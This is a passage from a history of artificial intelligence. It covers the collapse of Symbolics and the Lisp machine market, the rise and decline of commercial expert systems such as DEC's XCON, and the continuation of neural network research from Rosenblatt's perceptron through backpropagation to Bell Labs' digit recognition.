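Symbolics's income from training and consulting doubled, but its product sales fell by 45% in two years. According to the article that Horton copied, the company lost more than $25 million in the 1987 financial year, then $4.5 million and $2.7 million in the next two quarters. By May 1988 it had announced six quarterly losses in a row. Sales of the Texas Instruments and Xerox machines had also been slow for months.

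LMI went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics lasted longer, but by July 1991 it was the only company still trying to sell Lisp workstations, and Withington put it at about a sixth of its peak size. It applied for bankruptcy protection on 27 January 1993 and spent more than two years looking for new capital or a buyer. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Symbolics (1996) reported that it had sold almost everything it owned in August 1995 for about $535,000, enough to buy four of its 3675s at their discounted 1985 price. A court closed the case on 7 May 1996. Ordinary creditors, who had claimed about $11.7 million, received nothing, and neither did the shareholders.

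### Why the market collapsed

Cheaper hardware was probably the main cause of the collapse. It explains why several manufacturers with different owners and managers lost sales at about the same time, and why the market did not recover. The timing also fits, since Zorpette wrote that business had been brisk until about the end of 1986, when workstations were becoming good enough for Lisp.

Falling demand for AI made the collapse worse, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the machines' price. Thomas Martin, who ran the AI programme at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, said in 1988 that AI was less broadly useful than people had expected and that companies had badly underestimated the training it required. Goldman (2020) blamed both Lisp on Sun workstations and the AI winter in *talk on CCL*, a message to a mailing list of Lisp users. He remembered a lavish AI conference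 in Seattle in 1987 and far less lavish ones afterwards. Symbolics was already losing money before that conference, so the change he described cannot have started its decline. The company had also sold machines to many of the people who could use one, and Francis Feeney, one of its lawyers, said that nobody had asked what would happen once that market was saturated.

The effect of military spending is less certain. Graylin and colleagues link part of the fall in sales to the end of the Strategic Defense Initiative, but that programme continued until 1993. The 1986 cuts to DARPA's computing budget fit the timing better. Jacob Schwartz's cuts to AI came after late 1987, too late to have caused the first losses, though they could have made a recovery harder. Without a breakdown of Symbolics's sales by customer, nobody can say how much of the fall came from military buyers.

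Symbolics also made expensive mistakes. It spent twice the industry average on research and development in 1987, and its engineers designed nearly everything themselves, including monitors. Moon recalled that they had wasted a lot of time on early versions of products that others soon made better and more cheaply. The factory was in California, far from the designers in Massachusetts. The 3600 series came out about a year late, and the Ivory-based machines about two.

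The investors caused some of the delay. To save money, they made the company postpone or cut work on a cheaper single-chip processor and stop a project to run its Lisp programs on Intel processors. These were two of its best chances of competing with Sun. Brian Sear, whom the board had hired in December 1986 to control costs, wanted to sell software separately from hardware, while Noftsker wanted to concentrate on expensive machines. The board forced both men out in January 1988.

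Graylin and colleagues consider management the fundamental cause, and they make a good case that Symbolics could have handled the change better, perhaps by becoming a software company early. But even better managers could not have funded processor development on Motorola's scale from a market of a few thousand machines. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, thought Symbolics would have failed even if demand for AI had not fallen, because it had ignored customers who wanted to run finished programs on cheap computers.

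### What research lost and kept

Researchers could move much of their work to other machines because they increasingly wrote it in Common Lisp, a shared version of the language first described in full in 1984. Acuff's tests are good evidence of this, because the same two programs ran on almost all of the 22 systems after one or two small corrections. SOAR failed on only one, a Macintosh.

But he could test only the central part of BB1, because its user interface was not in standard Common Lisp and was harder to move. Programs that relied on Symbolics's windows, graphics or debugging tools had the same problem. A laboratory could keep its old machines for a while or rewrite that part of the software, and either choice took time away from research. Programmers who moved to a Sun also gave up an environment that many considered the best available.

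The change saved research laboratories money. For the price of one Symbolics 3650, a laboratory could buy three Sun-3/60s with 8 megabytes of memory and Lisp software. By about 1989 KSL had 34 Explorers but only two Symbolics machines, and it did much of its routine work on 80 Macintoshes, 15 of which contained Lisp boards from Texas Instruments. The Lisp machine companies' investors and creditors lost far more money than the researchers who used the machines.

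Many of the ideas outlasted the companies. Lucid and Franz gave their Sun products garbage collectors that, like Moon's, concentrated on recently created objects. Lisp had needed automatic memory management long before there were Lisp machines, and the National Research Council credits it with a strong influence on later languages, including Java. Java's success in the 1990s brought garbage collection to millions of computers without special hardware for it.

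## The collapse of the expert-system market

Cheaper workstations let customers run expert systems without buying an expensive Lisp machine, but they did not rescue the companies that sold the software. Some expert systems saved their owners millions of dollars a year, but buyers had to supply the specialist knowledge and keep it up to date, which took more work than most companies had expected.

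### How a chain of rules works

An expert system stores facts about the current case and a set of rules, each with conditions and an action. A separate program, the inference engine, looks for a rule whose conditions match the facts, carries out its action and then looks again. Suppose a computer maker receives an order for a machine with a disk drive. The order does not include a controller, the circuit board that connects the drive to the computer, and the machine's only cabinet is full. Three simplified rules can complete the order:

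- If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller.
- If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.
- If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has room, put the controller in that cabinet.

At first only the rule about missing controllers applies, so the engine adds a controller. That controller needs a slot, so the engine adds a cabinet and then puts the controller in it. The order of these steps follows from the facts, which change each time the engine applies a rule, and not from a sequence the programmer specified.

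MYCIN, Stanford's medical program, worked in the opposite direction. It started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would support it and asked the doctor for any facts they required. (Its rules also had certainty factors, numbers for how strongly they supported a conclusion.)

Vendors called an inference engine without any rules a shell. An early example was Stanford's EMYCIN, or "Empty MYCIN". To fill a shell, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rules that caused it. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Edward Feigenbaum still insists that a few hundred well-chosen rules can match a skilled professional's decisions.

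### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known commercial expert system checked orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 components, chosen from 420, and orders often left out something the computer needed to work. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program for the job and failed.

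John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon began work on the problem in December 1978. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the resulting program, which DEC called XCON. It added missing parts to orders and drew diagrams showing technicians where everything went. The first version had about 250 rules, took one person about three months and could handle only simple orders. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules. *The Formative Years*, also by McDermott, reports that XCON needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

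In June 1980, XCON had 772 rules, of which 480 were specifically about configuring computers. Histories often give the smaller number as the program's original size.

DEC tested XCON on 50 recent orders in late 1979. Six experts found 12 mistakes in the results, all of which McDermott could easily correct. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980. An order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible rules to apply at each, so trying every sequence would have been hopeless. But the rules contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable step almost every time, and XCON had to try alternatives only when it arranged one group of circuit boards. Lighthill had expected this kind of success from narrow, detailed knowledge.

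By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* puts the savings at $25 million a year, while DEC claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system together. DEC sold computers to people who built expert systems, so it had a reason to estimate high. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Feigenbaum said that maintaining XCON cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. Even the lower estimate of savings is about nine times that, so XCON almost certainly paid for itself.

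### The cost of changing the rules

XCON later grew to at least 2,500 rules, which DEC had to keep revising because its products kept changing. By 1989, 59 technical staff were maintaining DEC's internal expert systems, a figure Haigh took from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an article by DEC's own team.

The simplified rules above show why changes took so much work. Suppose the company introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. The first rule adds an unneeded separate controller, and the second adds a cabinet to hold it. An engineer who notices the extra cabinet has to trace it back to a rule about disk drives, add an exception, and check that the exception does not break anything else.

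Larger systems need more checking because any two rules might interact. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 772 rules make 297,606 pairs and 2,500 rules make 3,123,750, or about ten times as many pairs from roughly three times as many rules. Most pairs never affect each other, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask. The work of checking must therefore have grown more slowly than the number of pairs, though someone still had to find out which rules interacted.

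McDermott wrote that adding knowledge was straightforward once he had got it from the experts. A former DEC employee remembered it differently in a comment on *AI memories*, a former industry analyst's post on the blog Software Memories. The commenter said that new rules often sent XCON into an endless loop, and engineers spent hours finding the cause. In this account, they eventually made the rules depend on a counter that forced them to run in a fixed order, which defeated much of the purpose of using rules. This is one person's memory, decades later, but the commenter also said that ordinary Lisp code handled the hardest arrangement of circuit boards, which fits McDermott's admission that the normal method did not always work there.

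DEC could spread the cost of maintaining its expert system over tens of thousands of orders, but a company whose system saved a few hundred thousand dollars a year could spend most of that on the salaries of a few specialists. A shortage of AI specialists had driven up their wages. Teknowledge, a leading vendor, needed Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI to build its customers' systems, and its six-month training course never had more than 24 people at a time.

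### Failure outside the domain

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly when a case went slightly beyond their rules. John McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN, if told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the treatment ended. A doctor knows this without a special rule, but MYCIN contained no general knowledge of what happens to an untreated patient. The National Research Council reports McCarthy's broader criticism that a small change in knowledge or practice could make such a program obsolete.

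Douglas Lenat, who had taught at Stanford, thought every expert system should start with the millions of everyday facts and rules that people share. In the 1980s he began writing them down in a project called Cyc, at a research consortium that large American companies had formed in response to Japan. Haigh writes that Lenat got more than $500 million for Cyc, but that looks like the budget of the whole consortium. In another session of the pioneers' meeting, Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), Lenat recalled that all the consortium's projects together received $40–50 million a year for about ten years. He said his team solved the three or four big problems he had foreseen and discovered about 136 others. Cyc moved to a separate company at the end of 1994 and now has about 30 million rules, but it did not make ordinary expert systems cheap to build in time to help the vendors.

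### A market much smaller than the forecasts

The Los Angeles Times article *Software Gang Puts 'Experts' in the Office* (1986) reported a forecast that industry revenue would rise from $245 million in 1987 to $570 million in 1989 and $810 million in 1990. Cutter Information Corp.'s trade newsletter article *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated American vendors' actual revenue, shown here in millions of dollars.

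| Source of income | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Mainframe tools | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Consulting | 20.3 | 24.2 |
| Total | 87.8 | 104.7 |

These figures are rough. The newsletter treated no single number as reliable, and a rival report by the research firm Ovum gave totals about twice as high. But even twice the 1989 total would be little more than a third of the forecast.

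Sales still grew by about 19% in 1989 on these estimates, but the struggling vendors had prepared for a market several times larger, and customers were moving to different products. Large companies wanted tools for the mainframes where they kept their data, while VP-Expert, a shell for personal computers, cost only $249 and had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools. The newsletter concluded that "the AI winter is over" and expected even better years in 1991 and 1992. At the 2018 meeting, however, its editor, Paul Harmon, said that demand for several expert systems in every company had never appeared and that the business model had been wrong from the beginning.

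### Four vendors

The leading start-ups were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and the Carnegie Group. Many of their first customers were also shareholders. General Motors and Procter & Gamble, for example, had stakes in Teknowledge, and DEC, Ford and Boeing had stakes in the Carnegie Group. The start-ups also benefited from government money. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company was earning a million dollars a month soon after its first product came out. He later considered this an illusion, because the buyers were research groups trying out a new technology. After the trials, they decided it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

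Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge had been earning about $20.5 million a year when falling software sales and high marketing costs pushed it into a loss, and that in a later quarter it lost $6.7 million on sales of $3.8 million. It dismissed 60 of its 200 employees and cut the planned price of its next product by 65%. In 1989 it merged with American Cimflex, a factory-automation company whose shareholders took 58% of the combined business, according to Tech Monitor. Teknowledge became independent again in the early 1990s and relied mainly on DARPA contracts. It went bankrupt in 2013.

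IntelliCorp, which sold KEE, the most capable of the Lisp-based tools, went through five chief executives. It moved from Lisp to C, a more common language, and began selling general programming tools. The software company KnowledgeWare agreed to buy it, but the deal collapsed in 1991 (*IntelliCorp, KnowledgeWare cancel merger*, Intelligent Systems Report, 1991).

Inference also rewrote its main product in C. The new version needed 3 megabytes of memory instead of 30–80, according to the market-research firm INPUT, but at first it lacked some advanced features, including reasoning about hypothetical situations. Lenat, who advised Inference, said that buyers usually turned such features off because they did not understand them. The company later moved into software for managing customer relations and sold shares to the public.

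The Carnegie Group, which McDermott had co-founded, grew to 300 people and more than $30 million in yearly revenue. It built a program that sorted news stories for Reuters and another that planned army logistics. Its owners sold it in 1998 for about $15 million, half its yearly revenue. Mark Fox, another founder, thought the price was low because the company had worked in too many different areas.

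Companies with different products and managers declined at about the same time, so poor management is unlikely to be the main reason. Several founders did blame bad chief executives, and Fox dismissed one who was ruining the Carnegie Group. Corporate computing departments were a more general obstacle. When Feigenbaum tried to move an IntelliCorp system from Shell's research group into everyday use, the manager of Shell's computers thought he was crazy to ask and refused to install Lisp on them.

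Customers who did value the technology often took the work away from the vendors. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp said that once an expert system became important to a company, it did not want to depend on a small supplier. Others found they could reproduce a simple set of rules in ordinary software. In the mid-1980s, some employees of the database company Oracle attended an all-day course Feigenbaum taught. By the afternoon coffee break, they had told him they could build the same thing into their own product.

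### Why relational databases lasted

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, came out of research at about the same time as expert systems. University-connected start-ups sold both, and the inventors of both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Oracle, which sold relational databases, became one of the world's most successful businesses. Haigh uses the comparison to show that the expert-system companies did not fail because of their academic origins.

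A company that bought an expert-system shell had to get its experts to explain judgments they might never have put into words. Databases were easier to fill because companies already had customer lists, invoices and stock records, which clerks could keep up to date. In 1987 the president of Fujitsu's laboratories, an enthusiast for AI, gave Feigenbaum a message for American researchers: "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Feigenbaum came to think that vendors had sold reasoning tools to customers who wanted answers.

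Databases also had SQL, a common query language, so a programmer trained on one company's product could soon use another's. Expert-system shells had no such standard. Brian McCune, who built AI systems for the military, doubted that one would have helped, because standards usually come after a technology succeeds. His explanation is more convincing, because databases replaced systems that nearly every large company already had, while expert systems often had nothing to replace.

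### How many systems stayed in use

The best evidence comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), a telephone survey of systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, companies had stopped using most of them, although about a third were still thriving. Systems were lost more often because users did not accept them, developers left, priorities changed or the move from development to maintenance was difficult than because they failed to meet technical or economic goals. Gill classed these as management problems, but the loss of developers and the difficulty with maintenance also reflect the technology, since a system that needs constant attention from a rare specialist is in danger whenever that person resigns. In Britain, *The use of expert systems in business transformation* found very little use of the technology, often for routine work.

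The market survived, however. The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that put North American sales at roughly $250 million, with more than 12,000 separate expert systems in use. The sales figure is more than twice the newsletter's 1989 estimate for American vendors, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Gensym, founded in 1986, built a substantial business on a tool for developing intelligent systems. Trilogy, one of whose founders had learned about XCON at Stanford, sold rule-based software for marketing and later helped apply the same methods to selling personal computers online.

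Other products survived under new names. The 1990 newsletter predicted that nearly everyone would say "knowledge-based systems" by the end of that year. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, explains that later in the decade companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic" and rules became central to network security. Some of the old vendors ended up selling "business rules", mostly to banks and government agencies. Harmon had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had 300 people working on them. These rules came mainly from manuals and regulations, so nobody had to extract them from experts. Sales of "expert systems" therefore understate how much of the technology lasted, but programs that enforce a rulebook do less than the vendors had promised.

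### Research and hiring after the bust

The bust hurt AI groups in companies most. By the end of the 1980s, start-ups were struggling to raise money. Corporate groups could no longer expect to get resources by calling their work AI, and some continued under other names.

Universities changed more slowly. Haigh found no sign that they dropped AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In 1991 the main American computing societies recommended that every computer science student learn some AI. But research grants became harder to get, which meant fewer opportunities for doctoral students and recent graduates. The loss therefore fell mainly on them and would not show up in counts of professors and courses.

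Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The drop in attendance probably exaggerates the decline in research, because boom-year conferences had also attracted vendors and their customers. The timing of the downturn varied. *AI Expert Systems Meet the Crisis of Expertise*, a paper for a 2026 history conference, describes a flourishing group of expert-system researchers around NASA in the 1980s and places the winter in federal computing in the mid-1990s. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

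Some of what the companies learned never reached universities. Peter Hart, who had worked on SRI's robot project, co-founded Syntelligence to build expert systems for financial decisions. He told historians at the 2018 meeting that after the company was sold, its staff's knowledge stayed inside a private business, where graduate students could not learn from it, and that later developers had to work much of it out again.

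## How neural network research continued, 1969–2012

Neural network research lost most of its American funding in the 1960s, before the supposed first AI winter, and regained it in the late 1980s, just as the expert-system companies were failing. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy, helped pay for both the perceptron of the 1950s and the training method that revived the field. Between those periods, research continued mainly in Japan, in Europe and in American departments of psychology, physics and engineering.

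### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's group built the Mark 1 perceptron at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory at the end of the 1950s, with money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) traced its history through interviews with researchers and the officials who funded them. The machine had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Fixed, mostly random wires connected the sensors to the intermediate units. Only the connections from the intermediate units to the outputs could change, and each needed its own motor to turn a dial, so the machine filled a room.

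Each output unit switched on if its weighted signals reached a threshold. Training changed a weight only after a mistake, by the amount

Δ*w* = η(*t* − *o*)*v*

where *t* is the correct output (1 or 0), *o* is the actual output, *v* is the signal on that connection and η is a small constant. A unit that wrongly stayed off therefore got larger weights on its active connections, and one that wrongly switched on got smaller ones. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights could do a task, this rule would find one in a finite number of steps.

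In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Navy showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron on an IBM computer. It correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious. But the perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not recognise that a square on the left and a square on the right had the same shape. Rosenblatt admitted this in print several times.

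### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had joined him at MIT, spent several years working out what perceptrons could not do. They published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. The simplest example of the problem is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which a unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the weights are *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and the threshold is θ, the unit has to meet four conditions:

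- With both inputs off, it stays off, so 0 < θ.
- With only the first on, it switches on, so *w*<sub>1</sub> ≥ θ.
- With only the second on, it switches on, so *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ θ.
- With both on, it stays off, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> < θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, this contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights work, however long the training lasts.

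Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the XOR problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, gave an example in which each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with a weight of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. It then sends a signal with a weight of −2 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5.

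| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Total reaching output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers already knew about XOR, which a 1961 review of the field had used to illustrate the limits of a single layer. Minsky and Papert proved their own theorems about whole images. They assumed that each intermediate unit is connected to only a small part of the image, because a perceptron is supposed to work by combining many simple local observations. They proved that to decide whether the number of black points is odd or even, at least one unit has to be connected to every point. On the Mark 1, that unit would need 400 connections, but the machine's units had 40 at most. Deciding whether a figure is in one piece also takes more and more connections per unit as the image grows. An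 ordinary computer program can do both tasks with very little memory.

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. This defends the perceptron well as a model of human vision, but less well as a useful machine. Minsky and Papert's case was weakest on networks with several layers of adjustable weights, which could in principle do these tasks. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would lead nowhere, and it turned out to be wrong.

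### Why American support ended

The usual story is that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. Minsky sometimes encouraged this story, and told an interviewer in 1981 that the book had stopped several thousand papers' worth of research. Papert (1988) mocked the story as a fairy tale in which other people had given him a part.

The dates do not fit the story well, because two of the three main American groups had left the subject by about 1966:

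- At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had invented a training rule similar to Rosenblatt's. Widrow's group tried repeatedly to extend it to several adjustable layers and failed. From about 1965 he used the rule in adaptive antennas instead, and other engineers later built it into modems and devices that remove echoes from telephone lines.
- At SRI, money for a neural network machine called Minos was running out. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it Lisp, then spent up to two years persuading ARPA to pay for a robot, which became Shakey.

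Only Rosenblatt, who had moved to Cornell's main campus, continued. When he died in a sailing accident in 1971, he was working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak.

Minsky had been making his arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, so he may have discouraged people before the book came out. But Widrow and the SRI researchers both told Olazaran that they stopped because nobody knew how to train more than one layer.

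Rosenblatt was also short of money. Marvin Denicoff of ONR recalled that his office could offer $40,000–50,000, while ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never got that much from ARPA, partly because he promised no practical use. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to raise more money well before 1969. Richard O'Brien, who ran Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year that had "melted like summer snow", and blamed the Mansfield Amendment. His figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's, although he may have included grants for Rosenblatt's experiments on memory in rats. The amendment dates from November 1969, so it can explain only the last part of the decline.

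More money might not have helped much. Marshall Yovits, who had approved ONR's early grants to Rosenblatt, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s because there was no practical way to build one. Researchers most needed a training method, followed by hardware.

In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) gave more weight to the success of symbolic AI, whose leaders by then had the laboratories, computers and ARPA support. In his view, this is why people read a book about single-layer networks as a verdict on all neural networks. Symbolic AI's success helps to explain why so few Americans tried neural networks again in the 1970s, though not why Widrow gave up in 1965.

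### Who kept working in the 1970s

American AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s covered only symbolic methods. Haigh found in Communications of the ACM that the leading textbook, by Patrick Winston of MIT, did not mention neural networks, and that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Most of the remaining neural network researchers called their subject pattern recognition, neuroscience or psychology, and relied on other sponsors.

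In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima developed the neocognitron in 1980 at the laboratories of NHK, the public broadcaster. It addressed the problem that Rosenblatt had failed to solve. One layer detected a simple feature, such as a short line, at every position in the image. The next layer responded if the feature appeared anywhere in a small neighbourhood, so its exact position mattered less. After several such pairs of layers, the network could recognise a digit that had moved or changed shape slightly. Shun-ichi Amari, at the University of Tokyo, developed the mathematics of how networks learn and store memories.

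Neural network research was also relatively strong in Europe. Teuvo Kohonen, at the Helsinki University of Technology, designed a network that groups similar inputs together on a map without being given correct answers. Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany and David Willshaw in Britain studied how orderly connections might form in the brain. Lighthill had wanted to protect this kind of work in 1973. None of these researchers depended on ARPA, so they could continue despite the agency's preference for symbolic AI.

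It was harder to work on neural networks in the United States. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT until 1975, later complained of Minsky and Papert's "political hostility" to his research, which he continued at Boston University. Paul Werbos described the missing training method in his 1974 Harvard dissertation, but hardly anyone noticed. According to the Wikipedia article *David Rumelhart*, the psychologists who made the method famous a decade later did not know of Werbos's work. By the mid-1970s the field's main theoretical problem therefore had a solution, but too few people were working on neural networks to find it and try it out.

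### Physicists and psychologists

The physicist John Hopfield moved from Princeton to the California Institute of Technology in 1980, partly for its computers. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Roots of Neural Networks*, he hoped to learn how the brain works, not to build an artificial intelligence. He was also affiliated with Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

In the network he published in 1982, every pair of units has a connection of equal strength in both directions. If each unit has a state *s* of +1 or −1, the network as a whole has an "energy":

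*E* = −½ Σ *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*j*</sub>

where the sum covers all pairs of different units, counted in both orders. Units take turns to add up their incoming signals and switch to the same sign as the total. Each switch lowers the energy, so the network has to settle eventually. With suitable weights, it settles into patterns stored in advance, and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Physicists knew this mathematics from the study of magnets, and many of them joined the field.

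The psychologists organised at about the same time. In 1979, Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson held a small meeting in La Jolla, California, for people who had been doing similar work without knowing of each other. Two years later, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing group at the University of California, San Diego. According to the Golden Goose Award, a prize for publicly funded research with unexpected benefits, money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation brought Hinton and other young scientists together there. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* says the National Science Foundation and ONR paid for Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton to model human thinking.

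Rumelhart and colleagues funded their 1985 report on training networks with a contract from ONR's programme on personnel and training and grants from the System Development Foundation. The foundation had owned the System Development Corporation, a contractor in DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s, and was giving away the money from the corporation's sale. Much of the money behind the revival was therefore meant for studying the mind, not for AI, so the researchers did not have to persuade the people who funded expert systems.

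### How backpropagation works

Rumelhart worked out backpropagation in 1982. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in *Nature*, brought it to a wide scientific audience. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently developed similar methods.

The difficulty had been how to correct a hidden unit. The training data show what the output should be, but not what any unit in the middle should do. Backpropagation works this out by passing the error backwards through the connections:

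1. Run the network on an example and record the output *o* of every unit.
2. For each output unit, calculate an error signal δ = (*t* − *o*)*f*′, where *f*′ is how quickly the unit's output changes as its input changes.
3. For each hidden unit, multiply the error signal of every unit it feeds by the weight of the connection to it, add up the results and multiply the total by the hidden unit's own *f*′.
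4. Change each weight by ηδ*o*, where δ belongs to the unit that receives the signal and *o* to the unit that sends it.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.7 when it should give 0. For a common type of unit, *f*′ equals *o*(1 − *o*), or 0.21 here, so the error signal is −0.7 × 0.21 = −0.147. A hidden unit with an output of 0.6 connects to the output unit through a weight of 0.5. The hidden unit's *f*′ is 0.24, so its error signal is −0.147 × 0.5 × 0.24, or about −0.018. If η is 0.5, the weight between the two units falls by about 0.044, and the weight from an active input to the hidden unit falls by about 0.009. These changes move the output for the same input slightly closer to 0.

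This works only if a unit's output changes smoothly. The units of the 1960s were either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually left the output the same and didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Training could also stop at a set of weights that no small change could improve, even though much better weights existed. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely mattered in their experiments.

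One early demonstration was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English aloud. Its input was seven letters at a time, and its output was the sound of the middle one. After training on a text of 1,024 words, it got 95% of the sounds in that text right and 78% in a new passage. DECtalk, a commercial product that used hand-written rules, was more accurate but had taken about 15 years to develop, compared with a summer for NETtalk. DECtalk's designer replied that the comparable part of his system had taken only three years.

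### New money as expert systems fell

Sixty people went to a neural network meeting in Santa Barbara, California, in 1985, and 160 went to its successor in Utah the next year. In June 1987, the first big international conference, in San Diego, drew between 1,500 and 2,000. About 750 attended the first Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference in Denver that November, and NIPS became the field's main conference. By one count that Olazaran cites, the number of researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Over the same period, LMI went bankrupt and Symbolics began to lose money.

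DARPA had to decide whether to fund neural network research too. It had invited short proposals in the summer of 1987 and received almost 300. In its final report, DARPA (1989) gave several other reasons for commissioning a national study, including the conferences, new programmes in Europe and Japan, and a "serious re-examination" of AI as a whole. Some people thought neural networks were the beginning of a new era in computing, while others thought old promises were being repeated.

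Widrow, who had given up on neural networks twenty years earlier, directed the study from October 1987 to February 1988. The panels heard about 250 presentations. The physicist Richard Feynman asked them what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and what other methods could do the same job. George Heilmeier, who sat on the steering committee, had put similar questions to AI researchers in the 1970s.

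The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had sponsored it, said he believed the technology was more important than the atom bomb. DARPA approved only $33 million for 28 months, and one of the programme's aims was to compare neural networks with established methods, including symbolic AI. Craig Fields, then the agency's deputy director for research, admitted the programme was a gamble, because no theory showed that large networks would do well on large problems.

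Even the smaller sum came to about $14 million a year, compared with the $5.2 million that DARPA's computing office spent on expert systems in 1988. Defence cuts later caused the neural network programme some trouble, so it may not have received the full amount. By 1989 the National Science Foundation, the Air Force, NASA and the National Institutes of Health also had neural network programmes. Werbos, whose dissertation had attracted little notice, helped run the National Science Foundation's.

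### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, used backpropagation to train a neural network, ALVINN, to steer a vehicle. ONR, the National Science Foundation and DARPA supported the work, which used the university's Navlab vehicles. ALVINN learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules for finding the road, as DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle did. The first version, from 1988, took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and distances from a laser scanner, passed them through 29 hidden units, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads.

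Later versions of ALVINN learned to steer in about five minutes from a person's driving. Because a competent driver stays in the lane, the training data had no examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau solved this by shifting each camera image sideways in software, as if the vehicle had drifted, and calculating the steering that would correct it. ALVINN then drove an army truck at highway speed, but it could handle only the kind of road it had been trained on, and it followed the road without planning a route or interpreting traffic.

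### Bell Labs and the second lean period

LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and combined backpropagation with layers like Fukushima's. His network scanned an image with the same small set of weights at every position, so it could find a stroke anywhere without learning each position separately. It had only about 10,000 adjustable weights. The US Postal Service, which wanted machines that could read ZIP codes, supplied the data. In 1989 the network learned from 7,291 digits and then misread about 5% of new ones. Training took three days on a Sun-4/260, one of the workstations that had outperformed Lisp machines.

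In 1996 NCR built a successor to the earlier network into its cheque-reading machines, which were soon processing millions of cheques a day. That same year AT&T, which then owned both NCR and Bell Labs, split itself up, leaving the researchers, the engineers and the finished product in three separate companies. The group that had made the product possible lost its backing even though neural networks were now in commercial use.

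IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes both symbolic AI and neural networks as academically unfashionable by the 1990s. Haigh, then a student at Manchester, recalled in Communications of the ACM that neural networks still seemed new and exciting in the middle of the decade and had just entered his university's main AI course. The two accounts mostly concern different groups, since a method can reach undergraduates while leading researchers are losing interest in it. Haigh also agrees that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

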